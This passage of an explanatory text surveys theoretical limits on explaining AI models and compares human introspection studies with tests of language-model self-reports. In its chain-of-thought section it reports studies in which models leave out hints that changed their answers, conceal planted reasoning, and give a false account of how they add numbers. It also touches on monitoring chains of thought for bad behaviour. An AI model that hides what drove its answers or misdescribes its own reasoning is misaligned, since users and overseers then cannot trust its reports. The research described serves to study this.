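The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, since a one-line program prints it. The record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The choice of programming language changes the measure by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. No general method can compute Kolmogorov complexity. Anyone can show that a rule is simple by writing a short program for it, but failing to find one does not prove that the rule is complex.

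Rao treats a model as a function $f$ from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as a simpler function $g$ that approximates it. The Kolmogorov complexity $K$ of a function is the length of the shortest program that computes it. Rao's *complexity gap theorem* is that if $K(g) < K(f) - c$, where $c$ is a fixed constant, then $g$ gives a different output from $f$ on at least one input. This is because if $g$ agreed with $f$ everywhere, the shortest program for $g$ would also compute $f$, so $K(f)$ could not be larger than $K(g)$.

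A complete account of a network's mechanism also determines every output, so it cannot be much shorter than $K(f)$ either.

But the conclusion is weak. It requires only one wrong output, possibly on an input that never occurs, and a stand-in that is wrong about one patient in a billion would be excellent for most purposes. The theorem also concerns the length of the shortest program, not the size of the network. If a page of code could reproduce everything a billion-parameter network computes, that page would be a complete account of the network's behaviour.

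Rao then argues that no regulation can combine unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error in those explanations. This follows only if "error" means the largest mismatch on any input. For a yes-or-no model, that error is at its maximum if the explanation gets even one answer wrong. Rao also says in his proof that the error becomes serious as the gap in complexity between the model and its explanation grows, but the bound he uses is the smallest possible change in one output, which does not depend on that gap. The argument does not rule out a regulation that allows a small average error.

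### Smooth functions of many inputs

An approximate explanation might be much shorter if small changes in the input make only small changes in the output. A function is *L-Lipschitz* if its output never changes by more than $L$ times the distance between two inputs. Rao considers such functions with $d$ inputs, each between 0 and 1. His explanation divides the space of inputs into small cubes and lists one output value for each. To keep the error below $\delta$, it needs a length of

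$$O\left(\left(\frac{L}{\delta}\right)^d \log \frac{L}{\delta}\right)$$

With $L = 1$ and $\delta = 0.1$, two inputs require 64 cubes, and ten inputs require about 1.1 trillion.

Rao concludes that the length of explanations grows exponentially with the number of inputs. But his formula gives a length that is sufficient, and a much shorter explanation may do. For example, the average of ten numbers is a smooth function, and "add them up and divide by ten" explains it completely. Rao also states a separate lower bound for every smooth function, but the average is a counterexample to that too. Even if the bound held, it would make the required length grow only in proportion to the number of inputs.

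The counting argument gives a sound version of the claim. Cutting each side of the ten-input space into 4 gives $4^{10}$ = 1,048,576 cubes. In the middle of each cube, the function can either rise or dip by 0.125, which is gentle enough for $L = 1$. Every pattern of rises and dips is a different smooth function, and no explanation accurate to 0.1 can fit two of them. There are as many of these functions as yes-or-no rules on 20 inputs, and a typical one needs about a million bits to explain, so smoothness alone does not make a function easy to explain.

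Real data often has more structure than that. Rao shows that if the inputs that occur lie on a surface of lower dimension, the exponent in his formula drops from $d$ to the dimension of the surface. In his example, a model takes 1,000 inputs but the data lie close to a 10-dimensional surface, so the exponent is 10. An explanation can be shorter still if it only has to cover cases close to one particular input. For scans close enough to a given one, it can be a single number, such as "about 0.9 for any scan nearly identical to this one". A doctor could not learn from this why the score is 0.9, but it is accurate, and it qualifies as an explanation under Rao's definition, which is based only on comparing outputs.

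### Performance and the length of an explanation

Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, relate the length of an explanation to how well the model performs. They state four conditions, or something each one requires, mathematically and prove that an AI system and its explanation cannot meet all four at once.

- **The environment is complex.** $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that turns the input $x$ into the right output $y$. The environment is complex if this length is large on average.
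- **The system performs well.** $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the system gives to the right output. The measure of performance is $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$, the logarithm of the perplexity. It is 0 bits if the system is certain of the right output and 3 bits if it gives that output a probability of 1/8.
- **People can interpret the explanation.** Suzuki and Wang do not try to define this. They use shortness instead, on the grounds that nobody can interpret a text that is too long to read.
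- **The explanation is completely faithful.** A fixed program, the interpreter, must be able to calculate from the text the probability of every possible output, as precisely as anyone likes.

This last condition concerns only outputs, as does Søgaard's formula for stand-in models, so it is closer to completeness than to faithfulness in the usual sense. Suzuki and Wang point out that counting the system's internal states as part of its output extends the result to its internal workings.

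For an explanation $e_x$ of the system's behaviour on the input $x$, they prove that

$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + L|e_x| + 2\log_2(L|e_x| + 1) \ge C(y \mid x) + c$$

Here $|e_x|$ is the number of characters in the explanation, and $L$ is the maximum number of bits per character, which is 7 for plain English characters. The constant $c$ does not depend on the system, the input or the output. Averaging over cases gives the general result that expected log perplexity plus expected explanation length is at least the expected complexity of the environment, apart from small terms.

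The proof builds a program for $y$ out of the explanation. Given the input $x$, the interpreter turns a completely faithful explanation into a probability for each possible output. A standard coding scheme then gives short codes to probable outputs and long codes to improbable ones, so the code for $y$ takes about $-\log_2 Q(y \mid x)$ bits. The explanation and this code together make up a program that turns $x$ into $y$, and it cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. The logarithmic term covers the bits needed to mark where the explanation ends, and $c$ covers the interpreter and the decoder.

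As an invented example, suppose the shortest program that gets from a question to the right answer is 5,000 bits long, and the system's log perplexity on that answer is 1,000 bits. The explanation has to supply most of the other 4,000 bits, or about 570 characters if we ignore $c$.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that people who want good performance in a complex environment should give up on complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of the behaviour that matter for the application.

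### How large the bound is in practice

It is hard to say whether 570 characters is realistic, because Suzuki and Wang give no value for any real system and acknowledge that there is little hope of computing their measure of complexity. They hypothesize that it is large for language, because nobody got a program to write good text until large language models came along.

They calculate that a small language model with 7 billion parameters of 8 bits each has 56 billion bits. A person reading day and night would get through about 4 billion bits a year. But the list of parameters is only one complete explanation. A much shorter one might exist, so the theorem's minimum could be far below 56 billion bits.

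For a single input $x$, the length of the output $y$ limits how long an explanation the inequality can require. A program can always quote the output, so $C(y \mid x)$ cannot exceed the length of $y$ by more than a constant. If a chatbot writes an answer of 3,000 characters, the inequality never requires an explanation much longer than that. If a network only answers "suspicious" or "clear", the output is a single bit and the inequality requires practically no explanation.

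Randomness in the right output lowers the requirement further, because it raises the complexity of the output and the log perplexity of even the best system by about the same amount. This leaves only information that a system can predict but no short program could generate. Suzuki and Wang prove that there is no limit to how much of this information an environment can contain. In their example, the right output is always the same long string with no pattern. A system that has learned the string performs perfectly, and a complete explanation of the system has to include the string.

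The bound can be much larger for a system's whole behaviour. Suzuki and Wang note only that an explanation of all of it must be at least about as long as the explanation for any one input. They do not draw the stronger result that follows from treating a whole batch of questions as one input. Suppose a system has learned the ten-digit phone numbers of a million people, and the numbers have no pattern. Each number takes about 33 bits, so the full list takes about 33 million bits. A complete explanation of the system must contain nearly all of that information, or about 4.7 million characters. Language models plausibly resemble this system to some extent, since they have learned many names, dates and places that nobody could work out from other facts.

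### Whether intelligible explanations have to be short

The phone-number system also shows why shortness is a poor stand-in for intelligibility. A complete explanation of the system would be "it looks up the name in this directory", followed by the directory. This is very long, but anyone can understand it. Suzuki and Wang consider the objection that a long text could be easy to interpret if it is regular, such as "01" repeated a million times, and reply that a regular text always has a short equivalent. That reply doesn't apply to the directory, which has no regularity but is still usable because people only need one entry at a time.

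Length seems to be a problem mainly when the parts of an explanation interact, because the reader then has to keep many of them in mind at once. Work on superposition and circuits suggests that explanations of neural networks often have this property, but the theorem does not show it.

The shortest program for a task may also be extremely cryptic, and it may take longer to run than the universe has existed, because Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on running time. Suzuki and Wang list this as a limitation. An explanation that a person could follow might therefore have to be much longer than their minimum.

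The constant $c$ depends on the interpreter, which represents what the reader already knows, and a longer interpreter weakens the bound. If the interpreter already contained the phone directory, the explanation could refer to it. The inequality therefore sets a minimum on the information in the explanation and its reader combined. A radiologist who reads an explanation of a diagnosis has years of training, and nobody knows how much of the required information she already has.

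The same reasoning seems to apply to explanations of experts' judgements, because the proof does not depend on parameters or training. Suzuki and Wang do not discuss human experts, so this is an inference, but the judgements of a radiologist who predicts well in a complex environment should not have a short and complete explanation either. The inequality applies to any text that allows a fixed program to calculate the probabilities of her judgements, and if no such text exists, they have no completely faithful explanation at all. As with the network, the bound is trivial for her yes-or-no verdict on one scan but could be large for everything she would say about every scan. The theorem is therefore not a reason to consider machines more opaque than experts.

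Neither Rao's theorem nor Suzuki and Wang's rules out a short answer to why a network marked a particular scan. Rao's theorem is about behaviour on all inputs. Suzuki and Wang's can apply to one input, but it requires an explanation to give the probability of every possible output. A doctor usually wants much less. "Without the patch in the upper corner, the score would have been below the threshold" can be true, short and useful while leaving out nearly everything about how the network works.

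### When attribution scores are no better than guessing

Attribution methods try to explain a model's output by scoring how much each part of the input contributed to it. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that some popular methods, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing when people use them to infer how a model behaves. The result covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete in this sense if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and on some reference input. It is linear if the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate scores.

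Even for a model with a single input, a complete attribution can fail to show how the score responds to changes in that input. Suppose two models both give a suspicion score of 0 for a patch of density 0 and a score of 0.6 for a patch of density 0.8. In the first, the score rises steadily with density. In the second, it peaks at a density of 0.7 and is already falling at 0.8. With density 0 as the reference, any complete method must give density an attribution of 0.6 in both models, so a doctor cannot tell from the attribution whether a slightly denser patch would get a higher score.

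The theorem assumes that the class of possible models is moderately rich, a condition that neural networks easily meet. If the doctor knew that the model was a straight line, she could infer from an attribution of 0.6 that the score rises with density. The theorem proves only that these methods can fail, so they may still work well on many actual models.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. In the example, one more run, with a density of 0.81, answers the question. They report that this simple approach can outperform many complex attribution methods on tasks such as finding spurious features or telling people what they could change to get a different decision.

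### The cost of finding a short explanation

Sometimes a short explanation exists but takes too long to find. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) study a single decision made by a yes-or-no function of $d$ binary inputs. They look for a small set of inputs that nearly settles the decision, meaning that if those inputs keep their values and the others vary at random, the output stays the same with at least a chosen probability.

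With 20 inputs, a computer can check every possibility. There are 15,504 sets of five inputs, and for each set the other 15 inputs have 32,768 combinations, so checking them all takes about 508 million runs of the function. With 1,000 inputs, there are about 8 trillion sets of five, and for each set the other 995 inputs have $2^{995}$ combinations.

Wäldchen and colleagues prove that the problem is hard even for methods that avoid checking every candidate set. It is complete for a class called $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$, which means it is as hard as any problem that combines a search through many candidates with a count of many cases for each one. If a margin of error in the probability is allowed, random sampling can replace the count, but the search remains. They also prove that, unless P = NP, no fast method can guarantee a set even roughly as small as the smallest one. Most computer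 scientists doubt that P = NP, which would mean that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

Some questions can be hard to answer even about models that people consider readable. In *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021) study one such question about decision trees. It involves stable cases, where a "yes" remains a "yes" whichever single feature changes. They prove that no fast method can answer this question for every decision tree, again unless P = NP. A person can follow a tree from the top to one decision and still have no practical way to answer some questions about the whole tree.

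Researchers who look for circuits inside a network face a similar search. The circuit for closing quotation marks that Gao and colleagues found has 12 parts, and a network with 1,000 parts has about $2 \times 10^{27}$ possible circuits of that size. A search with many candidates is not always hard. Route planners, for example, find the shortest of an enormous number of routes in seconds. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) examines how hard it is to find circuits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) cites that paper in its work on finding circuits automatically with provable guarantees.

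In one version of the search for the smallest circuit, researchers remove parts by randomising them and specify in advance which parts they may remove. If they may remove only inputs, the problem is the same as finding the smallest set of inputs that nearly settles the decision, which Wäldchen and colleagues showed to be hard. The general version must be at least as hard. Gao and colleagues instead froze the removed parts at their average activity, so their version needs a separate proof.

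All these hardness results concern the worst case. They show that no fast method works on every function or every tree, but the networks people train may be easier. Practical methods find small circuits but don't guarantee that they are the smallest that would do the same job.

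## Asking the decider for its reasons, in people and in language models

A doctor who wants to know why a colleague made a diagnosis usually asks her. Language models can also generate fluent explanations of their own outputs. To check whether an explanation is faithful, researchers need independent evidence of what produced the decision. Psychologists have looked for such evidence in people for almost a century, and AI researchers now use similar methods on models.

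### What people report about their choices

In the best-known case against self-reports, *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements and choices. They looked for situations in which a factor demonstrably affects what people do, then asked people what had influenced them.

In Nisbett and Wilson's most famous study, 52 passers-by compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked whether it had mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

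In another study, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later had to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that they liked the box.

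When the researchers suggested that the pairs had affected their answers, about a third of the students agreed that they probably had. Nisbett and Wilson doubted that this was real awareness, because the number of students who claimed an influence did not match the number who had probably experienced one. In an invented example, 20 out of 100 students who saw a pair answer "Tide", compared with 10 out of 100 who did not. The pair then accounts for about 10 answers. If five students say that it influenced them, the number claiming an influence is 50% of the number probably influenced. In the actual study, this percentage ranged from 0 to 244% across eight target words.

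Nisbett and Wilson also drew on an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. The hardest solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord in motion, and they typically found the solution within 45 seconds. Slightly less than a third of them mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning. Some people had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, which helped no one, yet all of these people credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played a part.

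According to Nisbett and Wilson, people explain their own behaviour by judging which causes seem plausible, much as an onlooker would, so their reports are correct when the real cause is also an obvious one. Experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley fit this account. People were less likely to help someone in distress when other witnesses were present. Participants denied that the other witnesses had affected them, and people who only heard a description of the experiments also predicted no effect.

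Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose most of their situations because they expected people to be wrong about them. The results therefore don't give an error rate for everyday explanations. The two also report that most of the factors they expected to matter had no effect, and that many they expected not to matter did have an effect. Overall, their predictions of the effects were no more accurate than the participants' reports.

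### Reasons for a choice nobody made

Another weakness of the stocking study is that it reveals an influence only in the group. Position must have affected at least one of the 52 people, but nobody can say who would otherwise have chosen differently. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to test individuals.

Johansson and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had not chosen, then asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed the switch at once in only 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Including those who said afterwards that they had noticed something raises the figure to at most 26%. Even when the two faces were fairly dissimilar and participants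 had unlimited time, they caught no more than 27% of the switches at once. The researchers call this effect choice blindness.

They then compared the reasons people gave after switches with those they gave for their real choices. Raters who did not know which were which found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty. Some reasons given after switches could apply only to the wrong face. One participant who had chosen a blonde woman said he liked the dark hair of the woman in the switched photograph. Other reasons could apply only to the original choice, as when a participant praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph he was holding.

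Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the experiment ruled out the possibility that participants had noticed the switch and been too polite to say so. The results show that people can sincerely give reasons for a choice they did not make. The reasons they give for their real choices may still be true, and the remark about the smile suggests that people sometimes give a genuine reason even after a switch. But because the two sets of reports were similar, a listener can't tell true reasons from invented ones by how specific or confident they sound.

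### Fitting a formula to an expert

Experts might know their own reasons better than shoppers do, because they make the same kind of judgement many times. To find out, researchers show an expert a large number of cases, each described by the same few cues, and fit a weighted sum to the judgements:

$$\hat{J} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_k$ are the cues, such as the density of a patch or the age of a patient, and the researchers choose the weights $b_1$ to $b_k$ to make $\hat{J}$ as close as possible to the expert's judgements. If the cues are on a common scale, the weights measure how much each cue contributes. The researchers then ask the expert to divide 100 points among the cues by importance. A radiologist might give 40 points to density, 30 to the edge of the patch and 30 to age, while the formula that best predicts her judgements gives them 70, 20 and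 10.

The psychologist Paul Hoffman set out this approach in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment* (1960). Paul Slovic and two colleagues later applied a related method to stockbrokers, who judged shares from a set of financial indicators. The most experienced brokers had the least accurate idea of how they weighted the indicators. In 1971, Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein reviewed many such studies and found that people commonly rely heavily on a few cues and overestimate the importance of minor ones.

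These comparisons assume that the formula accurately describes how the expert thinks, an assumption Hoffman warned against. He took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where two minerals can have the same chemical composition but different structures. Similarly, a formula can reproduce an expert's judgements without describing the thinking behind them.

Suppose a broker scores each share out of 10 for growth and for safety, and rates the share by the *lower* of the two scores. She rates shares with scores of (6, 7), (4, 3) and (8, 9) at 6, 3 and 8. A formula that averages the two scores and subtracts 0.5 gives the same ratings, so a researcher might conclude that she averages them. If she says she goes by the lower score, she is right, even though the formula fits all three ratings. Only a share such as (9, 3) would reveal the difference, because she would rate it at 3 and the formula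 would give 5.5. Rudin's objection to stand-in models therefore applies to people too. When an expert's stated weights disagree with the fitted ones, the expert may be mistaken, or the formula may be a poor description of what she does.

### Whether the questions were fair

In a 2014 critical review, *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks argued that many studies of this kind test awareness poorly. A fair test has to cover the information that drove the decision, take place before people forget it, and be sensitive enough to detect partial knowledge.

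The stocking study may fail the requirement about relevant information. Nisbett and Wilson themselves suggest that people may have carried over a shopping habit of holding off on garments they see early in favour of later ones. Someone who looks from left to right and switches to each new pair unless it seems worse will end up with the right-most of four identical pairs. Because she compared quality throughout, she can truthfully deny that she chose by position. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that the usual sceptical interpretations of the stocking case fail to identify what introspection should be expected to detect.

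This reply is a good reason not to treat the stocking study as proof that people are blind to their own reasoning. But a shopper who says she chose the right-most pair because its fabric was better is still wrong, because the fabric was the same. The reply also has little force against choice blindness, where some participants cited features that the face they chose did not have.

### Hints and the chain of thought

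Many language models write a chain of thought, step-by-step text that comes before the answer. A reader may take it for a record of how the model reached the answer. The standard test of whether it is one resembles Maier's experiment with the cords. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint towards a particular option, and look at the cases where the hint changed the answer. They then check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

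For example, a model might answer C to a chemistry question, but answer A when the user adds "I think it's A, but I'd like your view". If its chain of thought for the second answer discusses only chemistry, it leaves out the remark that changed the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports the results of a 2025 Anthropic study that used six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that influenced its answers 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Both are reasoning models, trained to write long chains of thought. The unfaithful chains were longer than the faithful ones, so length did not indicate faithfulness. In the same study, when training rewarded models for answers in a way that increased their use of hints, they still mentioned the hints in fewer than 2% of cases.

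Young then ran the test on 12 models whose parameters are public. Each model answered 498 questions once without a hint and once with each of six types of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hint influenced the answer in 10,276 runs, a little under 29% of those with hints. The rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The type of training and the model family predicted this rate better than size did. Models acknowledged "sycophancy" hints, which play on the tendency to agree with the user, in 53.9% of cases, but "consistency" hints in only 35.5%.

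These figures are much less precise than they look, because someone has to decide whether a chain of thought acknowledges a hint or merely mentions it. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. The newer results are good evidence that models differ widely, but small differences between two models may only reflect how the researchers scored the text.

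A keyword search also found references to the hint in about 87.5% of chains of thought but only 28.6% of final answers. Young suggests that models recognise the hint's influence and systematically suppress it in what they present to the user. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave out most of the chain. Either way, a user who sees only the final answer will usually find no mention of the hint.

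*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) describes a variation in which the planted influence is inside the chain of thought. The researchers inserted, for instance, a sentence telling the model to avoid mentioning Einstein, with either a mild justification (pseudo-scientific groups have co-opted his name) or an extreme one (hatred of humans). They then checked whether the model would disclose the reason for leaving him out. The inserted reasoning influenced the models' outputs, but the models did not disclose it.

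These tests can miss other causes that a model leaves out, because the researchers know about only the one they planted. Another approach is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. If a model gives the same answer after someone has corrupted its written reasoning, that reasoning probably did not produce the answer. Young recounts that Tamera Lanham and colleagues tested earlier Claude models this way, by cutting chains short and inserting mistakes. The answers depended on the chain much more in some tasks than in others.

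Bowen Baker and colleagues, whose work Young cites, argue that a chain of thought can be highly informative to someone monitoring a model for bad behaviour even if it does not match the model's internal computation. But a chain's omission of a factor is poor evidence that the factor did not affect the decision.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

When researchers give a model a hint, they know one thing that influenced its answer but not how the model used it. Tracing the steps inside the network can sometimes show how the model reached the answer. Lindsey and colleagues used their attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59.

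Researchers found that Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths. One path estimates the sum. Features for adding something near 57 lead to a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60", which leads to one for "the sum is near 92". The other path works out the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9", which leads to one for "the sum ends in 5". Haiku answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

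The researchers then asked Haiku how it had got the result. Its answer described adding the ones to get 15, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. This is the method children learn at school, but nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying a 1. The researchers checked that the same features were active in the longer conversation where they asked for the explanation, so Haiku had not changed its method.

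They also tested the last-digit feature by intervening on it in a different setting. The feature is active when Haiku completes a reference to the 1995 volume of the journal *Polymer*, volume 36, because the volume number ends in 6 and the year before the journal's founding ends in 9. When they replaced this feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature therefore helps determine the last digit, at least in that case.

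Other models also seem to add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. They propose that the models add by rotating these points like the hands of a clock. For example, on a dial marked from 0 to 9, moving 6 steps from 0 and then 9 more ends at 5.

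Lindsey and colleagues explain Haiku's mistake by noting that it learned to add and to explain addition in separate ways. Its explanations imitate training text in which people describe how people add, while its method of adding developed because it produced correct answers. This is close to Nisbett and Wilson's theory of human reports, since in both the explanation comes from general beliefs about how such results arise. The evidence against Haiku's account is stronger than the evidence about the shoppers because it includes a partial trace of the model's steps. However, that trace has the usual limits of attribution graphs, and the example covers only one sum and one model.

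### Planting a concept and asking about it

Haiku's false account of its arithmetic leaves open whether models can ever report on their internal states. Lindsey (2026) tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* by putting a known concept into a model's internal activity and asking the model whether it noticed anything.

To find the pattern for a word $w$, Lindsey recorded the activity $h_w$ at one layer when the model received the request "Tell me about $w$", and subtracted the average activity $\bar{h}$ for other words. He then added a multiple $s$ of this pattern to the model's activity during a different conversation:

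$$v_w = h_w - \bar{h}, \qquad h \rightarrow h + s\,v_w$$

In that conversation, researchers told the model that they might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the answer was coherent, said yes, named the right concept, and reported the injection before using the word for it. The order matters because a model that has already written "constellations" for no obvious reason could infer from its own text that something was wrong.

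Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, roughly two thirds of the way through the network. In 100 trials without an injection, it and the other publicly released Claude models in the study never claimed to detect one. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model said it detected nothing and added, "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At high strengths, the injected concept dominated the output and the model could no longer answer the question.

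Lindsey ran several controls. To test whether injections made the model more inclined to say yes, he injected the same patterns while asking unrelated questions to which the answer was no, and found no increase in yes answers. He also tested whether the model claimed to detect a thought because this let it write the word for the injected concept. He told the model to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing, and the success rate was still 18% in 50 trials. Random patterns had to be much stronger before the model reported anything, and even then it did so in only 9 of 100 trials.

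In another experiment, similar to the trick with the photographs, Lindsey put an out-of-place word, "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether the model had meant to write it. Opus 4.1 normally said that it was an accident. When he also added the pattern for "bread" to the model's internal activity from before the reply, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its judgement therefore depended partly on that activity and not only on the text. Most people in the photograph experiment failed to notice the switch, but the model's disowning of "bread" does not show that it is better at introspection. A stray word is far more conspicuous than a different face, and being asked about the word strongly suggests that it was a mistake.

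Lindsey stresses that the models usually fail, and that much of what they add, such as descriptions of how the thought feels, may be made up. When he asked "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the setup, only 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injection.

### What later work confirmed and disputed

Other researchers have repeated the basic finding in models whose parameters are public. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that Qwen-32B detected an injected concept even when researchers injected it only during the first turn of the conversation, before the question. The model's output probabilities carried up to 1.66 bits about which of nine concepts had been injected. A perfect report would carry about 3.17 bits if all nine were equally common.

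Training can improve such reports considerably. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites work by Rivera and Africa, who trained models to detect injected concepts. The best model detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts that had not appeared in the training, with no false alarms. Untrained models may have this ability but rarely show it, or the training may have created a new detector for this one task.

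Naming an injected concept is usually harder for a model than detecting that something has happened. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) tested six models that process both images and text, and those that often reported that something had happened did not reliably name the concept. Gemma-3-27B named it in 31% to 33% of trials. Among the models that could be compared, it was the only one that named the concept more often when asked about its thoughts than under the injection alone.

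The opposite arrangement, in which researchers supply the "yes" and the model only names the concept, also works. *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) used models with a different design from ordinary transformers and started their replies with "Yes, I detect an injected thought." The injected word was then the most likely next word in 49 of 101 cases for Mamba-3 and 93 of 99 for Nemotron. This suggests that once a model has answered yes, the injected pattern may supply the right word without any further self-knowledge. As the paper notes, the result does not establish that the models would have detected anything on their own.

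Researchers also disagree about the yes answers. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) reviews evidence that injections make some models more likely to say yes in general, although *Did I See It or Think It?*, like Lindsey, found no such effect on unrelated questions. The review adds that a random pattern of the same size is a weak control, because it may disrupt the model's processing to a different degree. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) avoids the yes-or-no question. The researchers inject a concept at different strengths into two sentences, ask which sentence has the stronger injection, and then swap the strengths and ask again. Neither a tendency to say yes nor a preference for one of the sentences can raise the score above the 50% expected from guessing.

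The most serious objection is that a correct report may not prove introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The report must depend on something internal that nobody could work out from the input, and it must come from a representation of the model's own states, not just from the states themselves. The paper compares this second distinction to the difference between an ordinary program, which uses the values in its memory, and one that can also obtain a description of those values.

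Some earlier experiments fail the first condition. Researchers computed labels from a model's internal activity, gave the model labelled examples, and asked it to predict the labels for new inputs. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers on only the model's initial encoding of the input words. The classifiers predicted the labels about as well as the model did, or better. On one task, they reached 50% accuracy against 46% for Llama 3-70B, and 57% against 48% for Gemma 3-27B. The models could therefore have predicted the labels from the input words, without consulting their internal activity.

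Lindsey's design meets the first condition, because the injected concept is nowhere in the text. But it includes only normal and injected trials, so "someone altered my activity" and "my current state is unusual" are true in exactly the same trials. Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, in which the prompt itself pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these as injections, even after being explicitly told to distinguish the two. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, but that the evidence does not show that they monitor their own states.

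This is a strong result for those four models, but Singh and colleagues could not run the same test on the Claude model that Lindsey used. Lindsey also concedes that his experiments do not directly show that the model represents its own state. The disagreement between the two papers is therefore more about how to describe the data than about the data themselves. Reports of injected concepts sometimes depend on internal activity, but nobody has shown that they involve more than detecting an unusual state and being biased towards a particular word.

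Singh and colleagues think accuracy alone cannot settle the question, since a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activity is unusually large could be very accurate. They call for evidence about the mechanism, and Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) provide some in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*. They injected a concept at one of ten places in a fixed text and asked the model to locate it. Certain attention heads, which are components of the attention layers, influence whether the model reports an injection, while others distinguish the ten positions. This explains part of how the detection works, but the heads could be responding to an irregularity without representing it as a change to the model's own state.

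### What a stated reason can be checked against

Researchers can compare a model's behaviour with and without a hint on the same question, from the same starting point, as often as they like. They can't do this with a person, because a person remembers the question. Johansson and colleagues ran into this problem when participants who noticed one switch became suspicious and looked out for others. The team had to reanalyse its data without the trials that followed a detection. In the stocking study, the researchers couldn't erase a shopper's memory of the first choice and have them choose again with the pairs in a different order.

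A network's internal activity is also much easier to change than a person's brain activity. Lindsey could add the pattern for "bread" to a model's earlier activity and leave everything else alone, but nobody can add a chosen concept to a radiologist's brain activity and check whether she reports it. Researchers studying people usually know only an external fact, such as which photograph someone pointed to, not why they chose it.

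Injecting a concept puts a network into a state that it would not normally reach, so success in the experiment does not show that the model can report its reasons for an ordinary answer. The addition example does concern an ordinary answer, but the researchers had to rely on an incomplete trace of the computation.

The success rates for people and models can't be ranked against each other, because noticing 13% of switched photographs, acknowledging 25% of hints and naming 20% of injected concepts are different tasks, each done under conditions the researchers chose. The figures also don't establish that people and machines are equally opaque. Peters (2022) disputes that claim on other grounds in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*.

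A stated reason, whether from a person or a model, is more useful as a prediction about other decisions than as an account of how this one was made. If a radiologist says she marked a scan as suspicious because of a patch in the upper corner, she should not mark an otherwise identical scan without the patch. A network's stated reason can be tested in the same way. An engineer can edit the image and rerun the network within seconds, while testing the radiologist requires waiting, or showing her other scans, until she has forgotten the original.

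## What scientists know but cannot put into words

Even an honest and accurate expert can usually state only part of what she knows. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi built an account of science around this idea in *Personal Knowledge* (1958), and later wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Such knowledge is tacit, meaning that a person uses it but cannot fully put it into words.

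### Relying on clues, attending to a whole

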